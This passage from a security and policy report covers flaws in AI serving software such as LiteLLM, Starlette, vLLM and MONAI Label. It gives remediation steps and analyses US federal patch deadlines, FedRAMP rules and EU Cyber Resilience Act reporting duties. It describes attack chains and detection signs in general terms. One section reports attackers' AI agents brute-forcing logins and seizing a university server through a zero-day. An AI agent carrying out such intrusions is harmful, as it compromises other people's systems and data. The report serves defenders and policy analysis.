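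A score of 6.5 may be fair for Starlette alone, because a framework's maintainer can't know what every program does with a rebuilt address. But the same weakness in LiteLLM has its own CVE number and a score of 9.8, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49468*. The most useful remedy is probably for each affected project to publish its own advisory and score, as LiteLLM did. However, Red Hat logged the LiteLLM flaw only on 22 June, a month after Starlette's disclosure, according to its *Bug 2491520 (CVE-2026-49468)* (2026).

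### Step one: find every copy

An insurer's security team may know about its official LiteLLM gateway but not about a second that a data team set up for a trial, or a third inside a chatbot the insurer bought. Clark warns that application teams often set up gateways without a security review, and that these may hold working keys that nobody monitors.

Operators must search container images as well as the packages installed on each server. OSTIF warns that AI tools often come bundled in images with their own copy of Starlette. An agent framework or similar package may also have installed LiteLLM as a dependency without anyone asking for it. BerriAI's March notice includes scripts for searching the logs of automated builds. The scripts matter because a temporary build machine could have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, leaked its credentials and been deleted the same morning.

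Operators are probably most likely to miss the copy inside a product they bought. GitLab's entry on BadHost links to at least eight Red Hat updates, though some may be for different versions of one product. If the chatbot's vendor supplies an SBOM, the insurer can search it. Otherwise, it should ask the vendor whether the chatbot includes the affected software. The insurer will usually have to wait for the vendor's fix, but it can restrict access to the chatbot in the meantime.

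### Step two: upgrade, or block the affected interfaces

Choosing a version is hard because the notices recommend different ones. Horizon3.ai and Help Net Security point to 1.83.7, which fixes the database and command flaws. LiteLLM's *Version Update* shows that the gateway's own repair for BadHost came only in 1.84.0, which also fixes CVE-2026-59822. BerriAI then found the same weakness elsewhere in the code and repaired it in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2. Version 1.85.1 therefore apparently lacks the later repair, even though its number is higher than 1.84.3. An operator who installed 1.83.10-stable, the version BerriAI recommended for the database flaw, would have needed to upgrade again.

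An operator who can't upgrade at once has some temporary options:

- For the command flaw, the project's advisory recommends blocking two addresses, /mcp-rest/test/connection and /mcp-rest/test/tools/list. Nothing else depends on them, since they only test connections.
- For the database flaw, Clark suggests a filter in front of the gateway that rejects keys containing database commands. The flaw is in a check that requests to the models pass through, so no single address can be blocked.
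- For BadHost, LiteLLM recommends a server in front of the gateway that rejects malformed Host headers. A common setting in nginx, a widely used web server, forwards the caller's header unchanged and may give no protection, so LiteLLM calls this a stopgap.

After March, operators also have to consider whether a new version is genuine. BerriAI has signed its Docker images since 1.83.0, so deployers can check the signature before installing one. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages BerriAI uses. Deployers could do the same, but waiting is risky when attackers try to exploit a flaw within days. A sensible compromise is to wait a day before installing routine releases, which would have been enough in March, and to install any release an advisory names as a security fix as soon as its signature has been checked.

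### Step three: update Starlette

Upgrading LiteLLM to a version with its own fix protects LiteLLM but not the insurer's other programs built on Starlette, which may include vLLM, internal dashboards and MCP servers. OSTIF published its fuller account of BadHost because operators were slow to install Starlette 1.0.1, so many have evidently missed this step.

OSTIF tells operators to rebuild and redeploy every container image and bundled copy, since updating the host machine leaves those unchanged. Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* lists repaired packages numbered 0.26.1 and 0.46.1, because Debian adds security fixes to old versions. A scanner that looks only for 1.0.1 would wrongly flag them. Debian left one older release unfixed as a "minor issue", which was reasonable given Starlette's severity score but less so for anyone running a gateway on that release.

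If the insurer has written its own access checks, its developers should also change them to use the path that Starlette received. OSTIF considers this the lasting fix and expects similar flaws to recur.

### Step four: replace every stored key

Upgrading prevents further theft but does not cancel keys that an attacker has already copied. Cancelling those keys is probably the step operators skip most, because much of the guidance omits or limits it.

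After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. Its notice on the database flaw, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer), recommends upgrading and reviewing past database queries but does not mention replacing keys. Its notice on BadHost recommends replacing keys created while the gateway was exposed. That would disable any key an intruder had made, but any provider keys the intruder might have read would still work. Horizon3.ai lists key replacement only among the measures for people who can't patch immediately.

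Clark's advice is the safest. Anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet should replace every virtual key, the master key and every provider key, even without proof of theft. The same applies to the database password and any other secret in the gateway's settings. Operators should upgrade before replacing the keys, because an intruder may be able to steal the new ones from an unpatched gateway. They should also cancel the old provider keys, because any stolen ones will otherwise keep working.

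The federal order did not clearly require agencies to replace stolen keys. In May, CISA gave them until the 11th to follow the instructions of LiteLLM's vendor, BerriAI, or stop using the software. An agency could have complied by following BerriAI's notice even if every stolen key still worked.

### Step five: look for an earlier break-in

Sysdig recorded an attack before the database flaw had an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, so an operator who upgraded on the day of the CISA listing may already have been attacked. Operators need to save their logs and a copy of the old container before upgrading, because rebuilding a container often deletes both.

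What to look for depends on the flaw:

- After the March attack, the signs are a file called litellm_init.pth among the Python packages and connections to the two addresses in LiteLLM's notice.
- For the database flaw, BerriAI supplies a search for suspicious past queries, which works only if the database kept a history. Clark also recommends checking the model providers' bills for traffic from unfamiliar addresses.
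- For the command flaw, Horizon3.ai advises looking for requests to the two test addresses and for programs that the gateway had no reason to start.
- For BadHost, SecWest lists characters that never appear in a legitimate Host header. LiteLLM adds unexpected new keys, users or settings in the gateway's audit log.

CISA's instructions have become more demanding on this point. stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette &lt;1.0.1 Leading to Routing Bypass* reproduces the September entry for Starlette, in which CISA warns that attackers could chain BadHost with the LiteLLM command flaw. According to the security vendor Security Arsenal, CISA also uses that entry to refer agencies to requirements for forensic triage, a first check for signs of intrusion.

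An operator who finds signs that an intruder ran commands should rebuild the machine from a clean image, since attackers in some of Microsoft's cases had left themselves a way back in. An operator who kept no logs can't rule out a theft and is better off assuming that the attackers have the whole database.

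## US federal patch deadlines: orders that bind agencies that run the software

In May 2026, CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with LiteLLM's database flaw. The deadline did not apply to private companies running the same gateway, even if they stored the same kinds of keys in its database. CISA's power to set deadlines comes only from a law about the government's own computer systems.

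Under title 44 of the US Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding operational directives, which federal agencies must follow. CISA, part of the secretary's department, writes them. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive now in force, cites these provisions and lists the exceptions, which are national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

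CISA cannot use this power to make a bank upgrade Ray or to make developers fix their software. In March it could in principle have told every civilian agency to stop using SGLang, but it could not have made SGLang's maintainers reply to messages.

The directive covers any system that handles an agency's information, including one that another organisation runs for the agency, but contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from the law firm Covington, adds that agencies must review their contracts and work out what to change. If a contractor hosts a chatbot for an agency and patches it late, the agency, not the contractor, is in breach of the directive.

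### From a list to a table

CISA created the KEV catalogue in 2021 under an earlier directive, 22-01. That directive gave agencies 14 days to fix a newly listed flaw and six months for older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) by Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners. CISA could also set shorter deadlines, as it did for LiteLLM in May. Another directive, 19-02, covered systems reachable from the internet.

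CISA lists a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it, but it rarely publishes the evidence, and its threshold may be lower than readers assume. On 26 October 2026 it listed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Three days earlier, the security software company CrowdStrike had reported only probes and failed attempts, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. CISA may have had better evidence by then, or it may count failed attempts as use.

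Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced both earlier directives. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by their CVSS severity scores, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains. They set the deadline for each flaw on each machine by answering four questions:

- Exposure: can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- KEV status: has CISA listed the flaw?
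- Automation: can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Technical impact: does a successful attack give total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system, or does it do less than that?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so agencies only have to judge exposure. The combinations below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

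| Type of flaw | Not in KEV, internal machine | Not in KEV, public machine | In KEV, internal machine | In KEV, public machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial control, not automatable | next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Partial control, automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Total control, not automatable | next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Total control, automatable | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

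When a listed flaw gives an attacker total control of an internal machine, the directive's table doesn't require agencies to check for a break-in if the attack can't be automated. Tenable's summary leaves out this exception. The table also allows the longest delay for a flaw that gives total control of an internal server, if CISA hasn't listed the flaw and attackers can't automate the attack. Tenable incorrectly describes that delay as reserved for flaws that meet none of the four criteria.

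"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. That could be a few weeks away for an AI server that a team rebuilds often, or years away for one that the team avoids changing.

CISA has defended the lighter treatment of internal machines by arguing that intruders already inside a network mostly use weak settings and valid passwords rather than software flaws, and that agencies should address this by other means, such as dividing up the network (quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, 2026). This is reasonable for office networks but fits shared AI servers less well. Many of those servers have no login, so an intruder can use them without a password or a software flaw, and may need only one flaw to take them over.

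Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, from another security vendor, objects that the table rates one flaw at a time while attackers combine them. Two flaws that could each be patched later may together let an attacker on the internet reach the centre of the network. This matters for AI software because LiteLLM's command flaw seemed to require a valid key, but did not when combined with BadHost.

### One flaw on two servers

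vLLM's video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, shows how the table works. In February 2026 CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and recorded no exploitation. Since the flaw lets an attacker run commands on the server, it presumably counts as total control.

If the directive's timelines had applied then, an agency would have had three days to fix a public vLLM server that accepted video, and 60 days to fix an internal one. If CISA had later added the flaw to the catalogue, the agency would have had three days to fix both servers and would have had to check them for intruders. The old KEV directive did not cover this flaw, because CISA had not listed it.

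An agency that got vLLM from Red Hat could not have met the three-day deadline by patching, because Red Hat seems to have finished its first repaired build 25 days after the advisory. The agency could still have taken the server off the public internet. Deadlines change when the facts change, so this would have moved the server into the 60-day group and left time to wait for Red Hat.

The hardest question is often whether a machine counts as public. Suppose an agency runs a public chatbot that accepts video and passes it to a vLLM server with no public address of its own. Tenable and Inside Privacy both describe a machine as exposed if outsiders can reach it at a routable internet address, which would make this server internal. But a stranger could still send it a hostile video through the chatbot. CERT/CC's definition covers any machine that untrusted people can access over public networks,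 "regardless of its physical or logical location", which could include this server. An agency would be wise to treat such a server as public, because a malicious file can exploit this flaw even when it arrives through the chatbot.

### Checking for an intruder

Three of the 16 combinations require what CISA calls forensic triage, a quick examination for signs of a break-in. The old directive had no such requirement. CISA's guidance on how to do it, which Inside Privacy summarises, is a recommendation, and it counts the hours from the moment CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue:

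1. Within 2 hours, the agency works out whether it has affected systems and calls in the response team.
2. Between 2 and 24 hours, it saves evidence that would vanish when a machine is switched off, such as the contents of memory, and then installs the patch.
3. Between 6 and 24 hours, it starts to isolate the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the attacker.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, it examines the evidence for unauthorised access, copied data and any way back in that the attacker left.
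5. Between 48 and 72 hours, it writes a report and decides whether to escalate.

The order of the second step matters for inference servers as it did for LiteLLM, because replacing a container can delete the evidence.

IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) finds the directive vague about what the check must include and expects the check to consist mostly of searching logs for known traces of an attack. That would be a weak test for a runtime because, as the ShadowMQ case showed, a hostile message to an internal queue may never appear in the ordinary request log.

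### Why some deadlines fell in August

Agencies had to update their policies immediately, including how they handle KEV-listed flaws, and had 60 days to update how they handle other flaws. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the timelines in the table, but CISA gave them only until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it.

The two dates probably belong to different duties. Each entry in the KEV catalogue has its own due date, which agencies already had to meet under the old directive. From the December date, they must also apply the table to everything else, including flaws that CISA has never listed. Infosecurity Magazine similarly writes that agencies need not meet the timelines in every case until then.

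CISA's listings since the summer fit this explanation. On 26 August it listed six flaws, two with a three-day deadline and four with a 14-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*. When it listed a Cisco flaw on 16 September, it cited directive 26-04, required agencies to check for intruders, and set a 19 September deadline for publicly exposed systems. It told agencies to judge each machine's exposure themselves, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*.

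CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, on 5 August and set the deadline for 7 August, a day less than the shortest window in the table. The windows are upper limits, so CISA can set earlier deadlines, and agencies can't count on having three days.

The deadlines are counted in calendar days, including weekends and holidays. CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images with AI, on Monday 23 November and set the deadline for that Thursday, Thanksgiving.

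The date on a listing can also be misleading. Ray's listed flaw worked through a browser, so it mainly threatened developers' laptops, which are not publicly exposed. CISA initially judged that attackers could not automate the attack. On that basis, the table would give an agency 14 days to patch a laptop and three days to patch a public server. The machines most at risk therefore had the longer deadline, unless CISA had revised its assessment by August.

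### AI software in the catalogue

The table shows the AI components from 2026 that CISA has listed, including those described in earlier sections. A dash means no confirmed date.

| Component | What it does | Flaw | Listed | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | builds AI agents | CVE-2026-33017 | by 27 March | 8 April |
| LiteLLM | AI gateway | CVE-2026-42208 | 8 May | 11 May |
| LiteLLM | AI gateway | CVE-2026-42271 | 8 June | 22 June |
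| Langflow | builds AI agents | CVE-2026-9198 | 5 August | 7 August |
| Ray | spreads work over machines | CVE-2025-62593 | 17 August | 20 August |
| MLflow | tracks experiments and models | CVE-2026-64849 | — | — |
| LiteLLM | AI gateway | CVE-2026-59822 | 2 September | 16 September |
| Starlette | web framework | CVE-2026-48710 | 2 September | 16 September |
| GPUStack | manages models on GPU machines | CVE-2026-102895 | 9 November | — |
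| MONAI Label | labels medical images | CVE-2026-133968 | 23 November | 26 November |

Most of these programs work around the inference runtime, building agents, routing requests, or managing machines and models. Outside checks of the catalogue found no entries for vLLM, LMDeploy or Ollama's Bleeding Llama. Attackers may prefer the surrounding programs, which hold more keys, or break-ins to runtimes may be harder to notice. An agency that patched only listed flaws would have left nearly every runtime flaw in this report unpatched, which is a good reason for the new directive to cover unlisted ones.

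The Langflow flaw from March shows how slow the old deadlines could be. GitHub made a detailed advisory widely visible on 17 March, and Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw within 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Sysdig said no public exploit code existed and attackers worked from the advisory. Agencies had until 8 April to patch, 22 days after the advisory. The second Langflow flaw also let strangers run code on a default installation, and Langflow's developers had fixed it in July. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) found no details of how attackers were using it.

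MLflow had a server-side request forgery flaw in its webhooks, the messages it sends to other programs when something changes. The headline of Pentest-Tools' page *MLflow Webhook SSRF* describes an attack that needs no login, uses a redirect to get past the address check, and returns the full reply to the attacker. The redirect resembles the gap in LMDeploy's first repair. MLflow's flaw is more serious because it returns the full reply, whereas nobody has shown that an attacker could read what LMDeploy fetched. The CVE record appeared on 17 August. Three days later, Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were using the flaw to steal credentials.

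The GPUStack flaw let an attacker skip authentication and act as an administrator, either by forging request headers or when the server in front of GPUStack was set up in certain ways, according to Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用確認脆弱性4件に注意喚起* (2026). The attacker could then read secrets or run code. The flaw resembles BadHost, in which programs also trusted a header that the caller controlled. Version 2.2.0 fixes the GPUStack flaw, and the CVE record dates from 4 November, according to the Pentest-Tools page *GPUStack &lt; 2.2.0*. CISA listed the flaw five days after the record appeared.

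Attackers' AI agents found the MONAI Label flaw. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, somebody gave a team of agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain command access. Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server. The third target ran MONAI Label. About 11 minutes after they began mapping the program, the agents found that its upload feature let them write files where they should not, and they then took full control of the server.

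Amazon's security team learned of this because the attackers had left their control server, which held the agents' whole history, open to the internet with no login. Amazon sells cloud and security services, so it has an interest in dramatic findings, but a recorded history is better evidence than most accounts of attacks. Amazon has only moderate confidence in its attribution to a group linked to China, which it based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets.

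Amazon found the control server on 10 September and published its report on 20 November. CISA listed the flaw three days later, and NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog* reproduces the notice. Agencies had three days to act on a flaw that attackers had been able to use for about eleven weeks. Amazon may have spent the time before publication arranging a fix with the project. Even so, the case shows the main weakness of any deadline that starts with a listing, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed and reported an attack.

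### Cloud providers and FedRAMP

Much of the government's software runs on rented cloud services, which agencies cannot patch themselves. The directive covers these services whether or not they are government-certified, and makes the agency responsible for them. IANS Research calls this unusually onerous. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, passes much of the duty to the providers.

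FedRAMP (2026) responded to the directive within six days. From 7 December 2026, the agencies' own deadline, every certified cloud service must follow new rules on finding, evaluating and repairing vulnerabilities. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules. It had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but decided that the monthly scans most providers relied on could not give agencies the assurance they now need.

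This is a stronger threat than any in the directive, since a provider that loses its certification may lose its government customers. But the duty to meet CISA's dates is less strict than the threat implies. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) states that providers "SHOULD" repair listed flaws by the dates in the catalogue, and uses "MUST" for more general duties, such as tracking and managing every flaw they find. FedRAMP said in its June notice that providers have to meet the dates unless they have valid technical reasons not to. A provider with such reasons can therefore miss a date and keep its certification.

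For flaws outside the catalogue, FedRAMP recommends deadlines that depend on the provider's certification class. If a flaw would have the worst possible effect on agencies, and attackers can reach the system from the internet and would probably exploit the flaw, the deadline is 12 hours for the strictest class, two days for the next and four days for the other two. The time starts when the provider has evaluated the flaw. A provider can meet the deadline by reducing the danger without removing the flaw, for example by blocking the vulnerable function.

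An agency would have three days to fix vLLM's video flaw on its own public server, while a cloud provider in one of the lower classes would have four, counted from a later starting point. On paper, this conflicts slightly with FedRAMP's statement that CISA has confirmed that providers who follow FedRAMP's rules will meet or exceed what the directive expects. In other respects FedRAMP is stricter than CISA. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. They must also ask whether a flaw is reachable over the internet, which FedRAMP considers a broader test than whether the machine is publicly exposed. That test might well include the vLLM server behind the public chatbot.

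The rules also discourage providers from starting new machines that contain a listed flaw. This would help keep old container images from bringing back flaws such as Ray's.

Private customers may benefit if a provider runs one service for everybody, because they would all use the same patched machines. They can't demand it, and a provider with a separate government version could still patch the commercial version more slowly. In a notice of 10 November, FedRAMP was still arranging to collect information on providers' progress, so it is too early to judge how many will comply.

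### Do binding deadlines work?

According to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, organisations fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA used these figures to justify the new directive.

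Verizon's figures are poor evidence on whether binding deadlines work, because they describe organisations in general, most of which presumably had no legal duty to follow the catalogue. "Fully" is probably also a demanding standard, since a company that missed a few machines would not meet it. The fall from 38% may show only that the same number of staff had more flaws to handle, which is CISA's explanation.

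The figures do give some evidence of how companies respond to advice. Tenable describes the catalogue as the industry's most widely adopted signal for deciding what to patch first. If that is right, many companies knew which flaws attackers were using and still had not fully patched most of them. The operators of open Ollama servers whom Xu and colleagues studied did far worse, but they had no catalogue entry to prompt them and many were probably hobbyists. In August CISA listed a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server for which a patch had existed for seven years.

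A fair test would compare how fast agencies and similar private organisations patched the same flaws, ideally before and after CISA listed them. CISA should have the agencies' half of this data, because directive 22-01 made them report their progress. But these reports may be unreliable. IANS Research says that the dashboard they feed depends on agencies to update it, and that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their systems. The new directive orders agencies to stop blocking them. An agency may block the scans for an innocent reason, such as an automatic filter, but CISA then cannot check what the agency reports.

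The old directive also had no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In Infosecurity Magazine, Denis Calderone of the AI security firm Suzu Labs questioned who would make sure that agencies do real risk assessments under the new directive, after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

At one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This supports CISA's claim that agencies can find time for urgent repairs by postponing the rest, but it comes from only one agency and does not show that the urgent repairs will be finished in three days. At the same 1% rate, an agency with a million open findings would have 10,000 to fix in that time.

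Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. He was probably right about the frequency. Between 5 August and 23 November, CISA set deadlines of three days or less for at least ten flaws, in software as different as Ray, PHP and Cisco's login systems. Each deadline obliges agencies to search for the software, even those that turn out not to have it.

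In some cases, meeting every deadline would not have prevented a break-in. In October an attacker combined three flaws to break into a fully patched Ivanti remote-access device, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. One of the three still had no patch when CISA set a deadline for patching another.

Binding deadlines probably make agencies patch faster, if only because security staff can point to a date when a manager doesn't want to interrupt a service. The public evidence doesn't show how much faster, and the effect is unlikely to be large where nobody checks the reports and agencies face no consequences for patching late.

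### Should private companies face the same deadlines?

CISA encourages everyone to adopt the directive voluntarily. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom have published similar guidance. A legal duty on private deployers would need a new law, because the existing power covers only federal systems.

The main argument for such a law is that the people harmed by a late patch often have no control over when it is installed. When an attacker broke into NEAR AI's inference server, customers' private chats were at risk, but they had no say in how quickly the company updated SGLang. The same applies to employees whose prompts pass through a shared server and to patients whose records a hospital's AI tool processes. Verizon's figures suggest that advice alone leaves many known flaws open. The burden might also be smaller than companies fear if most flaws could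 wait, as they could at the agency CISA examined.

In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at the firm Wiley call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warn that people may misread them as a schedule that every organisation should follow. They also point out that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. This is a serious gap for AI software, as CERT/CC's notes on SGLang showed.

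Patching quickly can also cause problems. Operators who rushed to install LiteLLM's new releases on 24 March got malicious ones, and the upgrade that fixed vLLM's video flaw stopped vLLM from starting on machines with federal encryption settings. A deadline that starts with a KEV listing usually leaves some days for others to find such problems, but a three-day deadline for an unlisted flaw might not.

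A small company would have trouble knowing that it had a duty. It may run LiteLLM only because a chatbot it bought contains a copy, and it has no equivalent of the tools that CISA provides to agencies. A regulator would also have to find out which companies were late. If CISA can't see reliably into the systems of about a hundred agencies that have to cooperate, it is unlikely to see into those of many thousands of companies that don't want it to look.

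Contracts may extend the deadlines to companies before any law does. Wiley expects contracting officers to start including them in federal contracts, and IANS Research expects parts of the directive, including the check for intruders, to appear in cyber insurance policies. An insurer could enforce these terms without inspecting anyone in advance, because it can refuse to pay after a break-in. However, insurance does little for the customers of an uninsured company, and an insurer might apply the three-day deadline without the rest of the table, requiring urgent work where CISA would allow months.

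If a legislature does act, it should probably start with companies that keep other people's data on servers that strangers can reach. The law could give these companies three days to remove the danger by installing a patch, switching off the vulnerable function or taking the server off the public internet, and longer to complete the repair. Closing a port takes minutes, and for a flaw in an internal queue like SGLang's it works even when no patch exists. If the flaw is in the interface that customers use, the company might have to choose between suspending the service and leaving it open to attack until the software's maker produces a fix, which CISA has no power to require.

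## EU and Chinese law: duties on those who make the software

The EU and China place legal duties on software makers, whereas CISA's deadlines bind agencies that run software. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company must tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. China's broader rule, in force since September 2021, requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited them.

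### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

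The duty falls on the manufacturer, which is roughly the company that supplies the product under its own name. It must report severe incidents, such as an intruder putting malicious code into the product, and actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable:

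1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification. This describes the flaw and the attack in general terms, along with what the company has done and what users can do.
3. For an exploited vulnerability, it sends a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

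The company files one notification through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notification normally goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) at the same time. The company uses the CSIRT in the country where it makes most of its security decisions. A company with no EU base uses the one in the country of its authorised representative, importer or distributor, or failing those, the country with most of its users. The CSIRT then passes the notification to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

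The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and how they can protect themselves. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if the manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT may inform users itself. Fines for breaking Article 14 can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

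The definition of exploitation appears narrower than the one CISA uses for its catalogue. The RondoDox botnet's attack on Ray almost certainly failed, so it would not have counted as exploitation under this definition. The attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy system is harder to classify because Sysdig had set it up to attract attackers.

### When the flaw is in someone else's runtime

Suppose a German company sells a records assistant that hospitals install on their own servers, and the assistant runs its model on vLLM. Under the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, the company is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the parts it didn't write. The guidance is not legally binding, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but national authorities will probably follow it.

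Under the guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise reporting is voluntary. If attackers have used a vLLM flaw only to break into a bank that installed its own copy of vLLM, the German company doesn't have to report it. The same is true if the flaw needs video input and the assistant doesn't accept video.

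If attackers use the flaw against a hospital's copy of the assistant, the company must report it. If the hospital calls at 9:00 on Monday and the company's engineers are fairly sure by 15:00 that the intruder came in through vLLM, the reporting period probably starts at 15:00. The Commission's test is whether an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The early warning is then due by 15:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 15:00 on Thursday. The company should probably warn every hospital that has the assistant, since each copy contains the same flaw.

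This rule spares hundreds of companies from reporting the same flaw in a shared runtime. But it also means the authorities may not hear about attacks on the runtime until those attacks reach a commercial product. Nobody has to report the break-in at the bank under this Act, because vLLM's developers give the program away and so don't count as its manufacturer. The bank may still have duties under other laws, such as the rule that breaches of personal data must be reported within 72 hours.

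The guidance also exempts exploitation from reporting if the manufacturer knew about it before 11 September 2026. CISA listed the exploited flaws in Ray, LiteLLM and Starlette before that date. A manufacturer that learned only afterwards that attackers had used one of them against its product would have to report the exploitation, even if it had known about the flaw for months.

### Handling the flaw and telling the maintainers

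A company that has nothing to report to the authorities must still handle the flaw in its product and report it to the component's maintainers. If it has written a fix, it must share the code with them. Among the exceptions Addleshaw Goddard lists from the guidance, the company needn't report a flaw that it can confirm the maintainers know about, or a flaw in a component that no longer has a maintainer.

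These duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, because they are in Article 13, which is not among the parts of the Act that apply early. Products on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The hospitals' assistant could therefore be covered by the reporting rules for years but not by the rules on fixing flaws.

For new products, the 2027 requirements go well beyond reporting and address several of the problems seen in AI software:

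- Products must have secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access. Ollama has no built-in login, and Ray had none switched on by default.
- Manufacturers must publish information about a flaw once they have released the fix. They may delay this in justified cases until users have had a chance to install it. Ollama's developers never published a notice about Bleeding Llama.
- Security updates must come separately from new features where that is technically feasible. Ollama's fix arrived in a release with web search and new models.
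- Manufacturers must have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports of flaws. SGLang's package page lists an address for business enquiries only.

The requirement for a software bill of materials is weaker. The list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". For the hospital assistant, vLLM is a top-level dependency, but the old copy of FFmpeg that caused vLLM's video flaw was inside OpenCV, which was inside vLLM. The manufacturer could comply with a list that left out FFmpeg. It also doesn't have to give the list to its customers, so the hospital might not be able to search it.

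All of these requirements apply to manufacturers. They would bind the German company, but not necessarily the developers of the runtime it uses.

### Services that run only on the provider's servers

Under the guidance, the Act covers software that users obtain and run themselves. Software that they only access remotely is a service, which is generally outside the Act. A company that offers a chatbot only through a website therefore has no duty under Article 14, even if attackers take over the SGLang server behind it.

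Some remote servers count as part of a product. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the server must process data at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed it or had this done under its responsibility. If a company sells a phone app that can't answer questions without the company's own inference server, the server is probably covered. If the app sends questions to another company's model, that company's server is not covered.

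If two companies ran the same version of SGLang and suffered the same break-in, only the one with an app would therefore have to report it. This makes sense in a product safety law, since the provider of a remote service can repair its own servers without asking customers to install anything. But the distinction also excludes companies like NEAR AI, at least for services that people use only remotely.

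Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers cloud providers of medium size and above, so many of these services do have security duties. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticizes the guidance for not resolving the overlap for services that fall under both laws. The coalition represents industry, which has an interest in fewer duties, but the criticism is reasonable when a company has to report one break-in twice under different rules.

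### When open-source stewards must report

The Act creates a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support such software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or a company, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going.

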